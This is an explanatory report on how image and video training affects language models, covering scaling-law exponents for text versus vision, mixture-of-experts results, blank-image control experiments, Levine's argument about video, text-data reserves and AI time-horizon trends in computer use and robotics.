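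The researchers blame most of the harm on the wording of captions. A caption such as "Hand unscrewing the lid of a glass jar" is written differently from most web pages, and the model has to learn both styles. They measured how far captions from three sources were from web text by comparing a language model's numerical summaries of each. The distance was 0.196 for captions taken from the web, 0.215 for those from the picture agency Shutterstock, and 0.286 for those rewritten by an AI model. The two more distant sources harmed text performance more, especially on the private notes. Three sources are too few to confirm this explanation, but it fits the finding that video without captions did not cause this harm.

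In a separate set of runs, Tong and colleagues combined up to 100 billion tokens each of text and images. Adding text to a fixed amount of images consistently improved image generation, while adding images to a fixed amount of text changed performance on text very little. They suggest that text helped because the tests of image generation start from written prompts, which a model with better language can follow more closely.

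Captions made the model worse at text, but Tong and colleagues found captioned images essential for generating pictures from a description and for answering questions about images. The model trained on all the kinds of data answered questions best. The gain on such questions from unlabelled video, mentioned earlier, wasn't specific to video, because replacing the 80 billion video tokens with text or captioned images also beat training on 100 billion tokens of questions.

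Small experiments in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) suggest why captions are hard to replace. In one, a model receives a picture of four handwritten digits and a recording of four spoken ones, and has to give a four-digit answer. The first digit of the answer appears only in the picture, the second only in the recording, and the third in both. The fourth is the last digit of the sum of one handwritten and one spoken digit, so neither the picture nor the recording alone gives any clue to it.

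Extra pictures without sound, or sound without pictures, helped with the first three digits but never with the fourth. The fourth required picture-sound pairs, and the model made no progress on it until it had about 2,900 different pairs and had processed about 40,000 in total, counting repeats. Mixing pairs throughout training cut the loss on the fourth digit by 0.60, compared with 0.15 when all the pairs came at the end. When they all came at the start, the model learned the sum and then forgot it.

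Silent video of someone opening a jar is like the pictures without sound. A model can learn from it how lids turn, but nothing in it connects the lid to the word "lid". Ma and Narayanan used tiny classification tasks, so their thresholds won't apply to large models, but the basic limit probably will, since a model can't learn a connection from data that contains only one side of it. The limit would apply less to narrated video, where some of the words match the picture.

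### Predicting a robot's next view

Tong and colleagues also tested whether general training helps a model predict the effects of actions. The model receives four frames from a moving robot's camera, along with a movement written as numbers in ordinary text, and generates the next view. To plan a route, it predicts the results of 120 sequences of eight movements and averages the five whose predicted final views are closest to a photograph of the goal. V-JEPA 2 plans arm movements in much the same way. The score is the error between the planned path and the path the robot took in the original recording.

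The baseline model was trained on 50 billion tokens of navigation data. Adding another 50 billion tokens of navigation data improved its planning moderately. Adding 50 billion tokens of unlabelled video instead improved planning more than any other option. Captioned images and even plain text also helped. Text may have helped because the movements were written as text.

In another experiment, the researchers fixed the total at 200 billion tokens and varied the share of navigation data from 0.1% to 25%. Performance was competitive at 1% and improved very little beyond that. The Dreamer 4 experiments also found that a small amount of action data was enough to connect a lot of video to a set of controls.

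One per cent of 200 billion tokens is still 2 billion, or about 1.5 million examples of five 256-token frames each, counting any repeats. When Tong and colleagues reduced the navigation data, they replaced it with captioned images and with YouTube clips that another AI model had annotated. Those annotations, about 12 million in all, describe the physical action that leads from one clip to the next. The model with 1% navigation data therefore had more of these action descriptions than the model with 25%, and they may have contributed to its performance.

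They may also explain why the model responds to commands in ordinary language. In the published examples, it generates plausible views when given the command "get out of the shadow!", although the navigation data contained only numbers. These are selected examples, and no success rate is given.

### How equal-compute curves give exponents

To find the best model size for a given budget, researchers train several models that all use the same amount of compute. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so

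C ≈ 6 · N · D

where C is compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. With 10²⁰ operations, a model with 500 million parameters can train on 33 billion tokens, one with a billion parameters on 17 billion, and one with two billion parameters on 8 billion. The smallest model may be too small to use all its data well, and the largest may not get enough data. Plotting loss against the logarithm of model size therefore gives a U-shaped curve. Tong and colleagues fitted a parabola to each curve and took its lowest point as the best size.

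They then repeated this with other compute budgets. The best model size N grows with compute C as N ∝ C^a, where a is the slope of a line through the best sizes on a plot with logarithmic axes. For example, if the best size rises from 300 million to 700 million parameters when compute grows tenfold, a is log₁₀(700/300), or 0.37. The exponent for tokens is b = 1 − a, because compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

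Each model has a text loss and a vision loss, which are lowest at different model sizes. For text, the lowest points give the exponents quoted earlier, a = 0.47 and b = 0.53, which are close to the even split that previous work found for language models. For vision, they give a = 0.37 and b = 0.63. With 100 times the compute, the best model for vision is 5.5 times as large and trains on 18 times as many tokens, while the best model for text is about 9 times as large and trains on about 11 times as many tokens.

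The gap matters more in large models. Since N ∝ C^a, compute grows as N^(1/a), and the best number of tokens grows as N^(b/a):

text: D ∝ N^(0.53/0.47) = N^1.13

vision: D ∝ N^(0.63/0.37) = N^1.70

vision tokens ÷ text tokens ∝ N^0.57

Going from one billion parameters to 100 billion multiplies the ratio of visual to text tokens by 100^0.57, or about 14. Going to a trillion multiplies it by 1,000^0.57, or about 51. The number of tokens a large model needs also depends on how many a small model needs. Suppose a one-billion-parameter model does best with 20 billion tokens of each kind. A trillion-parameter model would then need about 48 trillion text tokens and 2,500 trillion visual ones, slightly more than all of YouTube at one frame a second.

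A developer training a single dense model can't choose one size that suits both text and vision. Tong and colleagues describe the choice as one between training too little on vision and using too much compute on text.

The figure of 51 is extremely sensitive to the token exponent for vision, though. If that exponent were 0.60 instead of 0.63, with the text exponent unchanged, the ratio would grow by a factor of 13 at a trillion parameters, and at 0.66 it would grow by a factor of about 275. An error of 0.03 would not be unusual, since changing only the fitting method moved one of Pearce and colleagues' exponents by 0.16.

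### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a large pool of small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. This lets the model have many more parameters without doing more calculation per token. One version that Tong and colleagues trained has 13.5 billion parameters, but the router picks 16 of 256 experts for each token, so each token uses 1.5 billion parameters.

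Text and pictures compete less when they don't have to use the same parameters. When Tong and colleagues gave them separate layers in part of the network and changed nothing else, text perplexity fell from 15.93 to 15.13. With SigLIP 2 as the encoder, replacing those separate layers with a shared pool of experts lowered it from 15.06 to 12.49. Image generation improved as well. Much of the text improvement from the experts would probably have occurred in a model trained on text alone, since extra experts are known to help language models.

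The router assigned more experts to text than to pictures, even though training pushed it to use all experts equally. Early layers had mostly text experts, while later layers had more experts that handled pictures or both. This is consistent with the fitted exponents, in which text benefits more than vision from extra parameters and vision benefits more from extra data.

Tong and colleagues repeated their scaling analysis with models that had 16 times as many experts as each token used. The last column of the table is derived the same way as before, with model size measured as the number of parameters each token uses.

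| Model | Text tokens | Vision tokens | Growth in the ratio of vision to text tokens, from 1 billion to 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | C^0.53 | C^0.63 | 51 times |
| Mixture of experts | C^0.59 | C^0.64 | About 10 times |

The gap between the exponents fell from 0.10 to 0.05, almost entirely because text now needs more data. Vision needs just as much as before. The smaller gap makes it easier to choose one model size for both, and Tong and colleagues expect a larger pool of experts to narrow it further. But needing more text is a drawback for a developer who is running out of good text.

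### Predicting pictures or only words

Tong and colleagues' vision exponents come from still images. The team measured vision loss on held-out pictures from CC12M, a collection of captioned web images, which doesn't test whether a model can predict how a scene changes. Video could need more tokens than images, because each frame repeats most of the last, or it could follow a different scaling law. Pearce and colleagues trained models to predict frames in game recordings and found a token exponent of 0.51 or 0.38, depending on how they divided up the frames. Both are below Tong and colleagues' 0.63 for vision, and the lower one is also well below their exponent for text.

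The difference between text and visual data is much smaller in studies that measure only how well models predict text. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models for *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*. The models take in text and images but produce only text. The researchers fitted separate scaling laws for plain text, captions, and documents that mix text and images, and got token exponents of 0.48, 0.48 and 0.47, respectively. They concluded that multimodal models scale much like language models. They also found that a model trained directly on image patches did as well as one with a separate image encoder, and slightly better when compute was limited.

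A group at Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, separate from ZimaBlue's developers, reached a similar result. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained mixture-of-experts models on 250 billion text tokens and up to 75 billion tokens of captioned images and illustrated documents, with no video. The token exponent was about 0.35 for text. For multimodal data, it was 0.31 with ten multimodal tokens per hundred text tokens and 0.38 with thirty. Vision therefore seemed to need slightly less extra data than text in the first mixture and slightly more in the second.

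The main difference in design is whether the training loss includes errors in the picture. Suppose the training data includes a picture of an open jar with the caption "she unscrewed the lid". Tong and colleagues penalise their model for errors in both the picture and the words. Wu and colleagues leave the picture out of the loss, so their model uses it only to help predict the caption. Their model can predict "lid" without learning visual details such as where the light falls on the glass. This is still mostly a language task, so it makes sense that it would scale like one.

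The older fits by Aghajanyan and colleagues, whose models did predict pictures, offer a rough check. If loss has the form E + A/N^α + B/D^β, the best number of tokens grows as C^(α/(α+β)). Their values of α and β are 0.18 and 0.22 for text and 0.13 and 0.13 for images, which gives these token exponents alongside the others:

| Study | What the loss counts | Text | Visual data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues, dense | Words and pictures | 0.53 | 0.63 |
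| Tong and colleagues, mixture of experts | Words and pictures | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Aghajanyan and colleagues | Words and pictures | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Shukor and colleagues, dense | Words | 0.48 | 0.47–0.48 |
| Wu and colleagues, mixture of experts | Words | 0.35 | 0.31–0.38 |

The gap appears where the model has to predict pictures, which supports the explanation. But the text exponents vary more than the gap does. Tong and colleagues found a text exponent of 0.59 and Wu and colleagues found 0.35, though both used mixture-of-experts models. Shukor and colleagues found an average token exponent of 0.66 for their mixture-of-experts models, which makes 0.35 look even more unusual.

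Differences in method could account for some of this. Wu and colleagues measured losses partway through long training runs, with the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) held constant after a brief warm-up. Tong and colleagues normally lower the learning rate during each run, which usually improves the final loss. The text, model designs and range of sizes also differ. Comparing the two exponents within one study is safer than comparing exponents between studies.

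### The compute cost of adding visual data

Tong and colleagues found that adding unlabelled video to training did not reduce a model's text ability. The two models they compared had trained on the same amount of text, but the one with video had trained on twice as many tokens in total, so it used more compute. A developer with a fixed amount of compute needs to know how much text ability would have improved if that extra compute had gone to text.

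Wu and colleagues estimated this by working out how much total compute a multimodal model needs to match the text loss of a model trained on text alone. With r multimodal tokens for each text token, the multiple is

(1 + r) · Γ

where Γ is the text compute the multimodal model needs, as a share of what the text-only model used. If multimodal data did nothing for text, Γ would be 1, and ten multimodal tokens per hundred text tokens would add 10% to the bill. The fitted Γ was 0.952, so the multiple is 1.1 × 0.952, or 1.047. The table gives this extra cost for each mixture, along with average scores on 16 text benchmarks for the largest model, which uses 3 billion parameters per token.

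| Multimodal tokens per 100 text tokens | Extra compute to match text-only loss | Score after 250 billion text tokens | Score after 250 billion tokens in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| 10 | 4.7% | 45.5% | 44.5% |
| 20 | 9.8% | 45.2% | 44.1% |
| 30 | 16.9% | 46.0% | 44.4% |

The multimodal models did slightly better than the text-only model when trained on the same amount of text, but slightly worse when trained on the same total number of tokens, which takes about the same compute. Scores on individual benchmarks changed by several points between checkpoints, so differences this small may be noise, but they are consistent with the estimated tradeoff between text and vision. Among text tasks, Wu and colleagues report the largest gains on puzzles about spatial layout.

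Multimodal data thus improved text performance enough to offset roughly half the resources it used. Some of that improvement may have come from the words in captions and illustrated documents rather than from the pictures. The result can't be applied directly to unlabelled video, which has no words. The estimate also assumes that the developer can choose a new model size for each data mixture, so a developer with a fixed model size may need more resources.

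Tong and colleagues compared models at 10²¹ operations. Their dense multimodal model had a perplexity of 13.3 on web text, against 13.6 for a text-only model. With mixtures of experts, the multimodal model did worse, at 12.3 against 12.0. The dense multimodal model's advantage is surprising if part of its compute was spent on pictures. The comparison may count only the compute spent on text, as Wu and colleagues do when they fit Γ. If so, the two papers' results agree, because a Γ below 1 also means that a multimodal model does better for the same text compute.

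### How large the experiments were

The scaling comparisons in Tong and colleagues' paper stop at 10²¹ operations. Their mixture experiment, with 1.5 billion active parameters and 1.04 trillion tokens, used about 9 × 10²¹ by the formula C ≈ 6ND. Wu and colleagues' largest run comes to about 6 × 10²¹, and the speech and text model from 2023 to about 8 × 10²¹.

The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Its training took roughly 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, about 36,000 times the maximum in Tong and colleagues' scaling comparisons and 4,000 times the total in their mixture experiment. Leading developers rarely publish how much compute they use to train their current models, but it is very likely more than for Llama 3.1.

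The 51-fold estimate is an even longer extrapolation. Under the vision exponents for dense models, increasing the best model size from one billion to a trillion parameters takes about 130 million times as much compute. Tong and colleagues expect the small loss on unfamiliar text to shrink with more training, and competition also fades with scale in the formula from Aghajanyan and colleagues. Neither group tested these predictions for text and video at anything near the size of a leading model.

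## Whether visual training improves reasoning in text

Adding images or video to training does little harm to a model's text ability and might improve it somewhat. Someone who has handled a lot of jars can read a description of a crowded shelf and work out which jar to move first. A model trained on images might likewise reason better about a shelf, a route or a stack of boxes described only in words.

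Whether visual training improves reasoning in text is hard to test because pictures in training data usually come with text. If a model gets better at written spatial puzzles after training on a million captioned photographs, the cause could be the photographs or phrases in the captions, such as "the cup to the left of the jar".

### Replacing pictures with blanks

*More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) separated the two. It came from the Tencent and Chinese University of Hong Kong group whose July paper estimated how much compute it takes to add images. The researchers trained pairs of models at six sizes, from 71 million to 3 billion parameters in use per token. Each model trained on 250 billion tokens of text and 75 billion tokens of captioned images and illustrated documents. One model in each pair received the real images, while the other received the same blank token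 in place of every piece of every image.

Suppose a document shows an open jar, followed by "she unscrewed the lid". Both models receive that sentence at the same point in training and after the same number of image tokens, but only one receives the image of the jar. As in the July paper, the loss is computed only on words. The text, order, model design and training settings are the same, so any consistent difference between the two models must come from what the images contain.

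Blank tokens take as much compute as real ones. The experiment can therefore show what a model learns from pictures, but not whether a developer would gain more by using the same compute to train on extra text.

The images had almost no effect on how well the models predicted ordinary text. Across the sizes and budgets compared, the loss without images ranged from 0.095% lower to 0.128% higher than with them, and averaged 0.006% lower.

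Predicting the text that accompanies images was another matter. The researchers measured the benefit as

gap = (L_blank − L_image) / L_image

where each L is the loss on that text. The gap grew from 3.35% at the smallest compute budget to 8.09% at the largest, roughly in proportion to C^0.256, where C is the compute spent on the image-and-text data. Ten times the compute makes the gap about 1.8 times as large.

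Much of this is expected, because a caption is easier to predict with the picture in view. More interestingly, larger training runs benefit more from the picture. That benefit must eventually stop growing, because even a perfect view of the jar doesn't show whether the writer chose "lid" or "top". Better caption prediction also isn't yet evidence of better reasoning when there is no picture.

### General language tests

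Wu and colleagues then gave the models 15 language benchmarks without any images. The image models' scores match those of the models with the most image data in the July paper, so they appear to be the same models. That allows a three-way comparison at the largest size:

| Training data | Average over 15 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Text only | 45.4% |
| Text, plus captions and documents with blanks for images | 45.8% |
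| Text, plus captions and documents with real images | 46.3% |

The differences are too small to mean much. The researchers trained each model only once, and at 590 million parameters the model with blanks did slightly better than the one with images.

Scores on individual benchmarks differ more, but the differences don't suggest that images improve reasoning about the physical world. The largest model with images scored 4.3 points higher than the one with blanks on SIQA, which tests common sense about social situations, and 0.8 points lower on PIQA, which covers everyday physical tasks. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, it scored 40.8%, against 45.0% with blanks. It had scored 43.7% shortly before the end of training, so some of that gap is probably noise.

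### Spatial tests

The spatial tests also used only words. They covered 15 benchmarks in six groups, and a model had to write out its reasoning before answering. The researchers tested the largest models 13 times during training, once every 25 billion tokens. The table gives the final scores and, in the last column, the average gap over all 13 rounds of testing.

| Kind of task | Blanks | Images | Final gap, in points | Average gap, in points |
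|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation: which object is where | 33.5% | 40.0% | 6.5 | 2.9 |
| Navigation: following a route | 42.0% | 44.6% | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Planning: building a tower of blocks | 21.0% | 27.6% | 6.6 | 5.2 |
| Relations such as "left of" | 41.2% | 44.0% | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Geometry | 44.0% | 48.1% | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| Physical common sense | 57.5% | 61.2% | 3.7 | −0.3 |
| All six groups | 39.9% | 44.3% | 4.4 | 1.9 |

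The final scores make the images look more useful than they were through most of training. Across the 13 tests during training, the average gap was less than half the final one, and in three tests the model with blanks was level or very slightly ahead. On physical common sense, the model with images was almost four points behind at the second-to-last test and almost four points ahead at the last.

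The benefit lasted only in the localisation, navigation and planning groups. Wu and colleagues point out that these tasks require a model to keep track of an arrangement or update it step by step, whereas a model can often solve the others with verbal rules or general knowledge. This explanation is reasonable, but they chose it after seeing the results and acknowledge that it doesn't establish a mechanism.

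The results on the planning problems were mixed. In each problem, the model had to list the moves that build a particular tower from separate blocks. On problems with five to twelve blocks, the largest model solved 16.6% with images and 13.0% with blanks. Out of 1,964 answers, the model with blanks gave 823 that obeyed the rules but contained too few moves to finish the tower, while the model with images gave 231. But the model with images broke the rules about twice as often, in many cases by trying to pick up a block with another on top of it.

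Wu and colleagues take this as consistent with a better grasp of the target arrangement. The model with images may also have become less likely to stop early, which would help with long towers but isn't obviously spatial knowledge.

Correct answers don't guarantee correct reasoning. The researchers read the reasoning for eight problems across all 12 models. Of 27 accepted answers, 13 had consistent reasoning and nine contained serious errors. In one problem, the largest model with images had to follow a route around a grid. It changed a move down into a move right and misplaced several objects, but still named the correct destination.

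### The July comparison

In July, Wu and colleagues had compared models trained on text alone with models that also received the 75 billion tokens of image-and-text data. They tested both on written mazes and written descriptions of maps:

| Parameters in use per token | Text only | With images and captions |
|---|---|---|
| 71 million | 28.2% | 27.9% |
| 128 million | 27.9% | 30.2% |
| 340 million | 26.4% | 32.4% |
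| 590 million | 29.9% | 38.9% |
| 874 million | 32.7% | 33.1% |
| 3 billion | 36.0% | 41.4% |

They called this the most compelling evidence of transfer from images to text, and said the benefit grows with model size. The results don't clearly show that growth, since the gap is 9 points at 590 million parameters, less than half a point at 874 million, and 5.5 points at the largest size. The 5.5-point gap is also unreliable, because the text-only model had scored 40.3% at its previous test, 25 billion tokens earlier.

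This comparison also gave extra captions to only one of the models, a difference the October experiment avoided. In October, the largest model trained with images averaged 42.0% on the same mazes and maps, and the one trained with blanks averaged 39.1%. The two papers asked the questions differently, so subtracting one gap from the other wouldn't measure the captions' effect, but the words in the captions may account for some of the benefit found in July.

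### Levine's argument about video and text

Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher at Berkeley and co-founder of the company Physical Intelligence, has an explanation for why visual data might add so little to general reasoning. In *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025), he asks why models that predict video haven't matched models that predict text. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Language models learn by a simple method, predicting the next word, and have acquired some of the abilities of human minds.
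2. Video models learn by a similar method from data that is closer to what people experience, but they haven't acquired comparable abilities.
3. Since the methods are similar, the difference probably comes from the data. *Three Controversial Hypotheses Concerning Computation in the Primate Cortex*, a reader's notes on Levine's post, puts it as the difference between data that people produce and data that cameras produce.
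4. People who write have already worked out how to represent the world. A model trained on their writing can copy those representations without discovering how anyone arrived at them.
5. The success of language models therefore doesn't show that the same method would produce humanlike understanding from observation.

Levine describes language model training as "an incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains". On this view, the model reconstructs a crude copy of the mind from the traces the mind leaves in text.

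He gave an example in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. A camera pointing out of a window records clouds, water, cars and pedestrians. A model could improve its predictions by learning how people move in crowds or how ice particles behave in clouds. Nothing in the footage indicates which matters more, whereas a written description of the same view has already left out the ice particles.

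The argument is an inference to the best explanation, so it's only as good as the case against other explanations. One alternative is that developers have made less use of video. Yang, Walker and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that video contains physical information that is hard to express in language, but that video generation has remained largely confined to entertainment. If so, premise 2 could describe a temporary state of the field. Levine answers in the interview that the idea of reaching intelligence by predicting video is older than the idea of doing so with text, yet text produced useful systems first. That doesn't settle the matter, because video also takes much more computation to process.

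Premise 2 has weakened somewhat since Levine wrote the post, because video models have now solved some mazes and other puzzles by generating frames. They do this on a far narrower range of problems than language models handle in words.

Premise 3 makes too sharp a distinction. A camera may produce the pixels, but a person usually decides where to point it, and many uploaded videos show people acting on purpose. A clip of a cook opening a jar shows the results of the cook's decisions, and the Minecraft experiments showed that a model can learn to imitate such decisions. The clip mostly leaves out the reasoning behind them, so a weaker version of premise 4 still holds, which is that text records more of people's thinking than video does.

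The most direct challenge is to premise 4. If OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever is right that training a language model already amounts to learning a world model, language models have done more than copy people's conclusions. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* notes that supporters of this theory appeal to the idea that language mirrors the structure of reality. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 424*, reports research from Berlin and Osnabrück in which language models' internal representations increasingly correspond to human ones. This doesn't settle which theory is right, because a model would show the same resemblance whether it had copied human minds or independently modelled the same world.

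The experiment with blanks fits Levine's argument in one respect. If general reasoning comes mostly from text, removing the images should weaken it only slightly, and it did. But those models never had to predict an image, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model can learn to reason through visual prediction. The lasting benefit on some spatial tasks also suggests that images provided something that 250 billion tokens of text hadn't.

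Training on pictures of text is a borderline case. *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence* (2026) compared training on images of document pages with training on text from the same documents. Training on the images consistently gave better results. The paper's explanation is that converting a page to plain text loses information from figures, equations and layout. This shows that visual input can improve a model's language ability, but Levine could easily accept the result because people wrote the pages.

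Levine still thinks video can be useful. He expects a robot to learn more from it when the robot has a job to do, because the job determines what is worth noticing. He compares watching without a job to watching a year of sport and only then learning that you have to play tennis. Someone who knew beforehand would watch differently.

### Visual knowledge from text alone

On the spatial tests, making the model larger mattered far more than giving it images. Even without images, the average score of the models with blanks rose from 15.1% at 71 million parameters to 39.9% at 3 billion. The largest of them did much better than the 874-million-parameter model with images, which scored 30.3%.

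Part of that rise is unrelated to space. The questions on physical common sense offer two answers, so guessing should give about 50%. The smallest model with blanks scored only 24%, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. The same model scored 68% on the full PIQA benchmark, where it didn't have to write out its reasoning first.

Other tasks are harder to explain that way. In one, the model has to name a shape from the coordinates of its outline, written as a string of numbers. The largest model with blanks got 60% right without having received any pictures, and the model with images got 71%, though both scores had been much lower at the previous test. On the tower problems, where a guess almost never works, the score of the model with blanks rose from 0.15% to 21% as model size increased. Its training text did include many picture captions, which describe visible things more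 often than most writing does.

Comparisons of models' internal representations give another kind of evidence. According to Quanta Magazine, a team at MIT proposed that very different models are converging on a shared representation of the world. If so, a language model and a vision model would place a jar and a bottle close together for the same reason, even though the language model had only read about them.

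Later work makes this convergence look less exact. Researchers often test it by checking whether two models choose the same nearest neighbours for an item. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that models agree less when there are more items to choose from. Given a picture of a car, a vision model may choose another car photographed from the same angle. A language model, given the caption, may choose the same make of car in a different position. Both choices are sensible but reflect different details. Text seems to be enough for a model to learn which things are alike, but less reliable for learning how they look from a particular place.

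Localisation and navigation tasks also depend on angle and position, which may be why images helped there. Patel mentions a Google DeepMind researcher's view that images transfer little to text because models represent them as compressed pixels, without the high-level meaning that words have. The Tencent models are a fair test of that view because they took in image patches directly, with no pretrained encoder to add meaning. Training on images had almost no effect on their general language ability, but it did help with some spatial tasks.

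### The same test with video

Both of the Tencent group's papers used still images, and their largest model used only 3 billion parameters per token. A photograph of an open jar shows where the lid is but not that the lid turned before it lifted, so we can learn little from these results about whether watching things change would help a model reason about change. Hwang and colleagues did use video and found no gain on WinoGrande, but they started from a finished language model that had already learned from text.

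A matched test would train several models from scratch on the same text and narration, giving each a different version of the same clips:

| Version of the clips | What comparing it with the row above would show |
|---|---|
| Blank tokens | – |
| One frame, repeated | The effect of seeing the scene |
| All the frames, in random order | The effect of seeing more views of it |
| All the frames, in the right order | The effect of seeing how it changes |

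If the models also had to predict the video, blank frames would be a poor control, because they are trivial to predict and the model would in effect have one task fewer. Comparing ordered and shuffled frames would then be more informative, though shuffling also makes prediction harder. Each version would need several training runs, since scores in the image experiment varied by several points between tests. The final questions would be in words and about change. For example, a lid turns a quarter of the way and sticks, someone turns it back, and the model has to say whether the jar is now open.

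## What video training changes in capability forecasts

Training on video could change forecasts of AI capability by postponing a shortage of training data, extending AI to work such as computer use and robotics, or improving models' general reasoning. Forecasters need to judge these effects separately, because a robot could learn to fold laundry from video without its model getting any better at law, and a developer with unlimited video could still run short of text.

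### How long a reserve of text lasts

Suppose that a developer's training compute grows fivefold each year, and that the developer splits it in the best way between model size and data. With the exponents that Tong and colleagues found for dense models, the number of tokens needed grows each year by

text: 5^0.53 ≈ 2.35 times

images: 5^0.63 ≈ 2.76 times

A reserve R times as large as today's training set then lasts

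years = ln(R) / (b · ln(g))

where b is the exponent for tokens and g is the yearly growth in compute. With ten times as much text as the developer uses now, that gives 2.303 / (0.53 × 1.609), or 2.7 years.

A developer would have a tenfold reserve if it trains on 50 trillion tokens today and can draw on the 500 trillion that Epoch AI estimated in 2024. That estimate already assumes that developers train on the good text five times. Without the repeats, the reserve would be twofold and would last ten months, so repetition accounts for 1.9 of the 2.7 years that a tenfold reserve would last. A forecaster who starts from 500 trillion tokens and then adds time for repeated data counts the repetition twice.

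The answer changes a good deal with the other assumptions:

| Change | Yearly growth in text needed | A tenfold reserve lasts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.35 times | 2.7 years |
| Compute grows threefold a year | 1.79 times | 4.0 years |
| Exponent of 0.59, from Tong and colleagues' mixture-of-experts models | 2.58 times | 2.4 years |
| Exponent of 0.35, from the Tencent group's models | 1.76 times | 4.1 years |
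| Model size stays fixed and all extra compute goes to tokens | 5 times | 1.4 years |

The last row is an extreme case of something developers already do. They often train a smaller model on far more text than would give the lowest loss for the training compute, because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

Because the need for tokens grows exponentially, even a large addition to the reserve buys little time. Doubling it adds ten months. The estimates of YouTube and other web video given earlier would add the following, under the original assumptions:

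| Value of the video, compared with the text | Extra time |
|---|---|
| 5%, if only the speech counts | 3 weeks |
| 40%, at Epoch AI's central rate of 22 tokens a second | 5 months |
| 2.6 times | 1.5 years |
| 8 times | 2.6 years |

These figures assume that a token of video can replace a token of text, and there is little evidence that it can. In the Tencent group's experiments, captioned images cut the text compute needed to reach a given text loss by 5% to 10%. If compute grows fivefold a year, that saving equals 12 to 24 days of growth. Unlabelled video has no words, so it may save less compute.

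Synthetic data, meaning text that a model writes for training, could matter more. Producing a token takes about a third as much compute as training on one, if the two models are the same size. A developer that replaced all its text with fresh synthetic text would therefore need about a third more compute, which is about two months of growth in training compute. Making synthetic text that contains anything worth learning is harder. In programming and mathematics, software can check the answers and discard the wrong ones, but no program can check an essay on jar design in the same way.

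Reinforcement learning also slows the growth in demand for text, because models learn from their own attempts at tasks. If its share of training compute rose from 10% to 50% in a year, the compute left for ordinary pretraining would grow 2.8-fold instead of fivefold, and demand for text would grow 1.7-fold. But reinforcement learning requires tasks with answers that people or software can score, and those are scarce too.

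If training sets keep growing 2.76-fold a year, even a supply of video a thousand times larger than today's training set would also run out in under seven years. For abilities that depend on text, the supply of video hardly matters yet. A forecaster who expects a text shortage should move its date back by only a few weeks to account for video, unless someone shows that video can replace text, which would justify a delay of years.

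### Time horizons across domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) is the widest comparison of AI progress across kinds of work. METR, a research non-profit, defines an AI system's time horizon as how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system succeeds at 50% of the time.

In early 2025, horizons for software, mathematics contests and science questions were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes, and doubled every two to six months. Computer-use horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, which put them about two years behind. The horizon for Tesla's driver-assistance software doubled much more slowly, about every 20 months. METR counted an hour of driving without the driver taking over as success at an hour-long task. It noted that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, was probably far ahead of Tesla, so the driving trend describes only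 Tesla's product. METR also included 18 tasks from RLBench, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, but its written findings give no separate trend for robotics. Its only measure of how long those tasks take humans was the length of the demonstrations.

METR (2026) found that AI time horizons on software tasks have doubled every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. By May 2026 the best model had reached at least 16 hours, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. AI also seems to be improving at office work beyond software. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, a 2026 study in which workers rated AI output on tasks from their own labour market, newer models beat older ones by a similar amount in most job families.

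METR's method allows a rough update for computer use. When METR has only an overall score, it assumes that the odds of failure multiply by about 1.8 each time task length doubles. The median task in *OSWorld 2.0* takes a person 1.6 hours, and the best agents fully completed 20.6% of tasks in June 2026 and 27.3% in a later run. If every task had the median length, those scores would correspond to horizons of about 20 and 31 minutes. If the computer-use horizon in March 2025 was one-fiftieth of a typical software horizon of 100 minutes, it was about two minutes. Growing from two to 20 minutes in 15 months means doubling every four and a half months.

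Computer use has therefore kept pace with software, but the gap is still at least thirtyfold. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a November survey, repeats METR's ratio of 40 to 100, which may still be about right.

However, the next tenfold increase could be harder. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that difficulty barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steeply. If computer tasks follow the same pattern, agents have just passed the range in which longer tasks are barely harder.

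None of this shows that video was responsible. The leading agents work from screenshots, and their developers don't publish the training data. In the one clean comparison, by Lu and colleagues, labelled screen recordings helped a small model, but written notes from GPT-5 may account for some of the improvement.

### Why the software trend doesn't carry over to robots

*ROSWORLD* (2026) comes close to isolating how much physical execution lowers performance. Five models each attempted 40 desktop tasks, first through the usual software interface and then through a robot that had to operate the device. Through software, they completed between 31 and 39 tasks. When the robot used a rigid probe, GPT-6 Astra completed 23, GPT-6.1 Sol 15 and Claude Opus 5.5 11, while two open models completed none. Giving the robot two hands raised Astra's total to 28 but cut Opus's to 3. Nearly every task a model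 completed through the robot was one it had also completed through software. The models could mostly work out what to do, but they lost about three-quarters of their successes when they had to do it physically.

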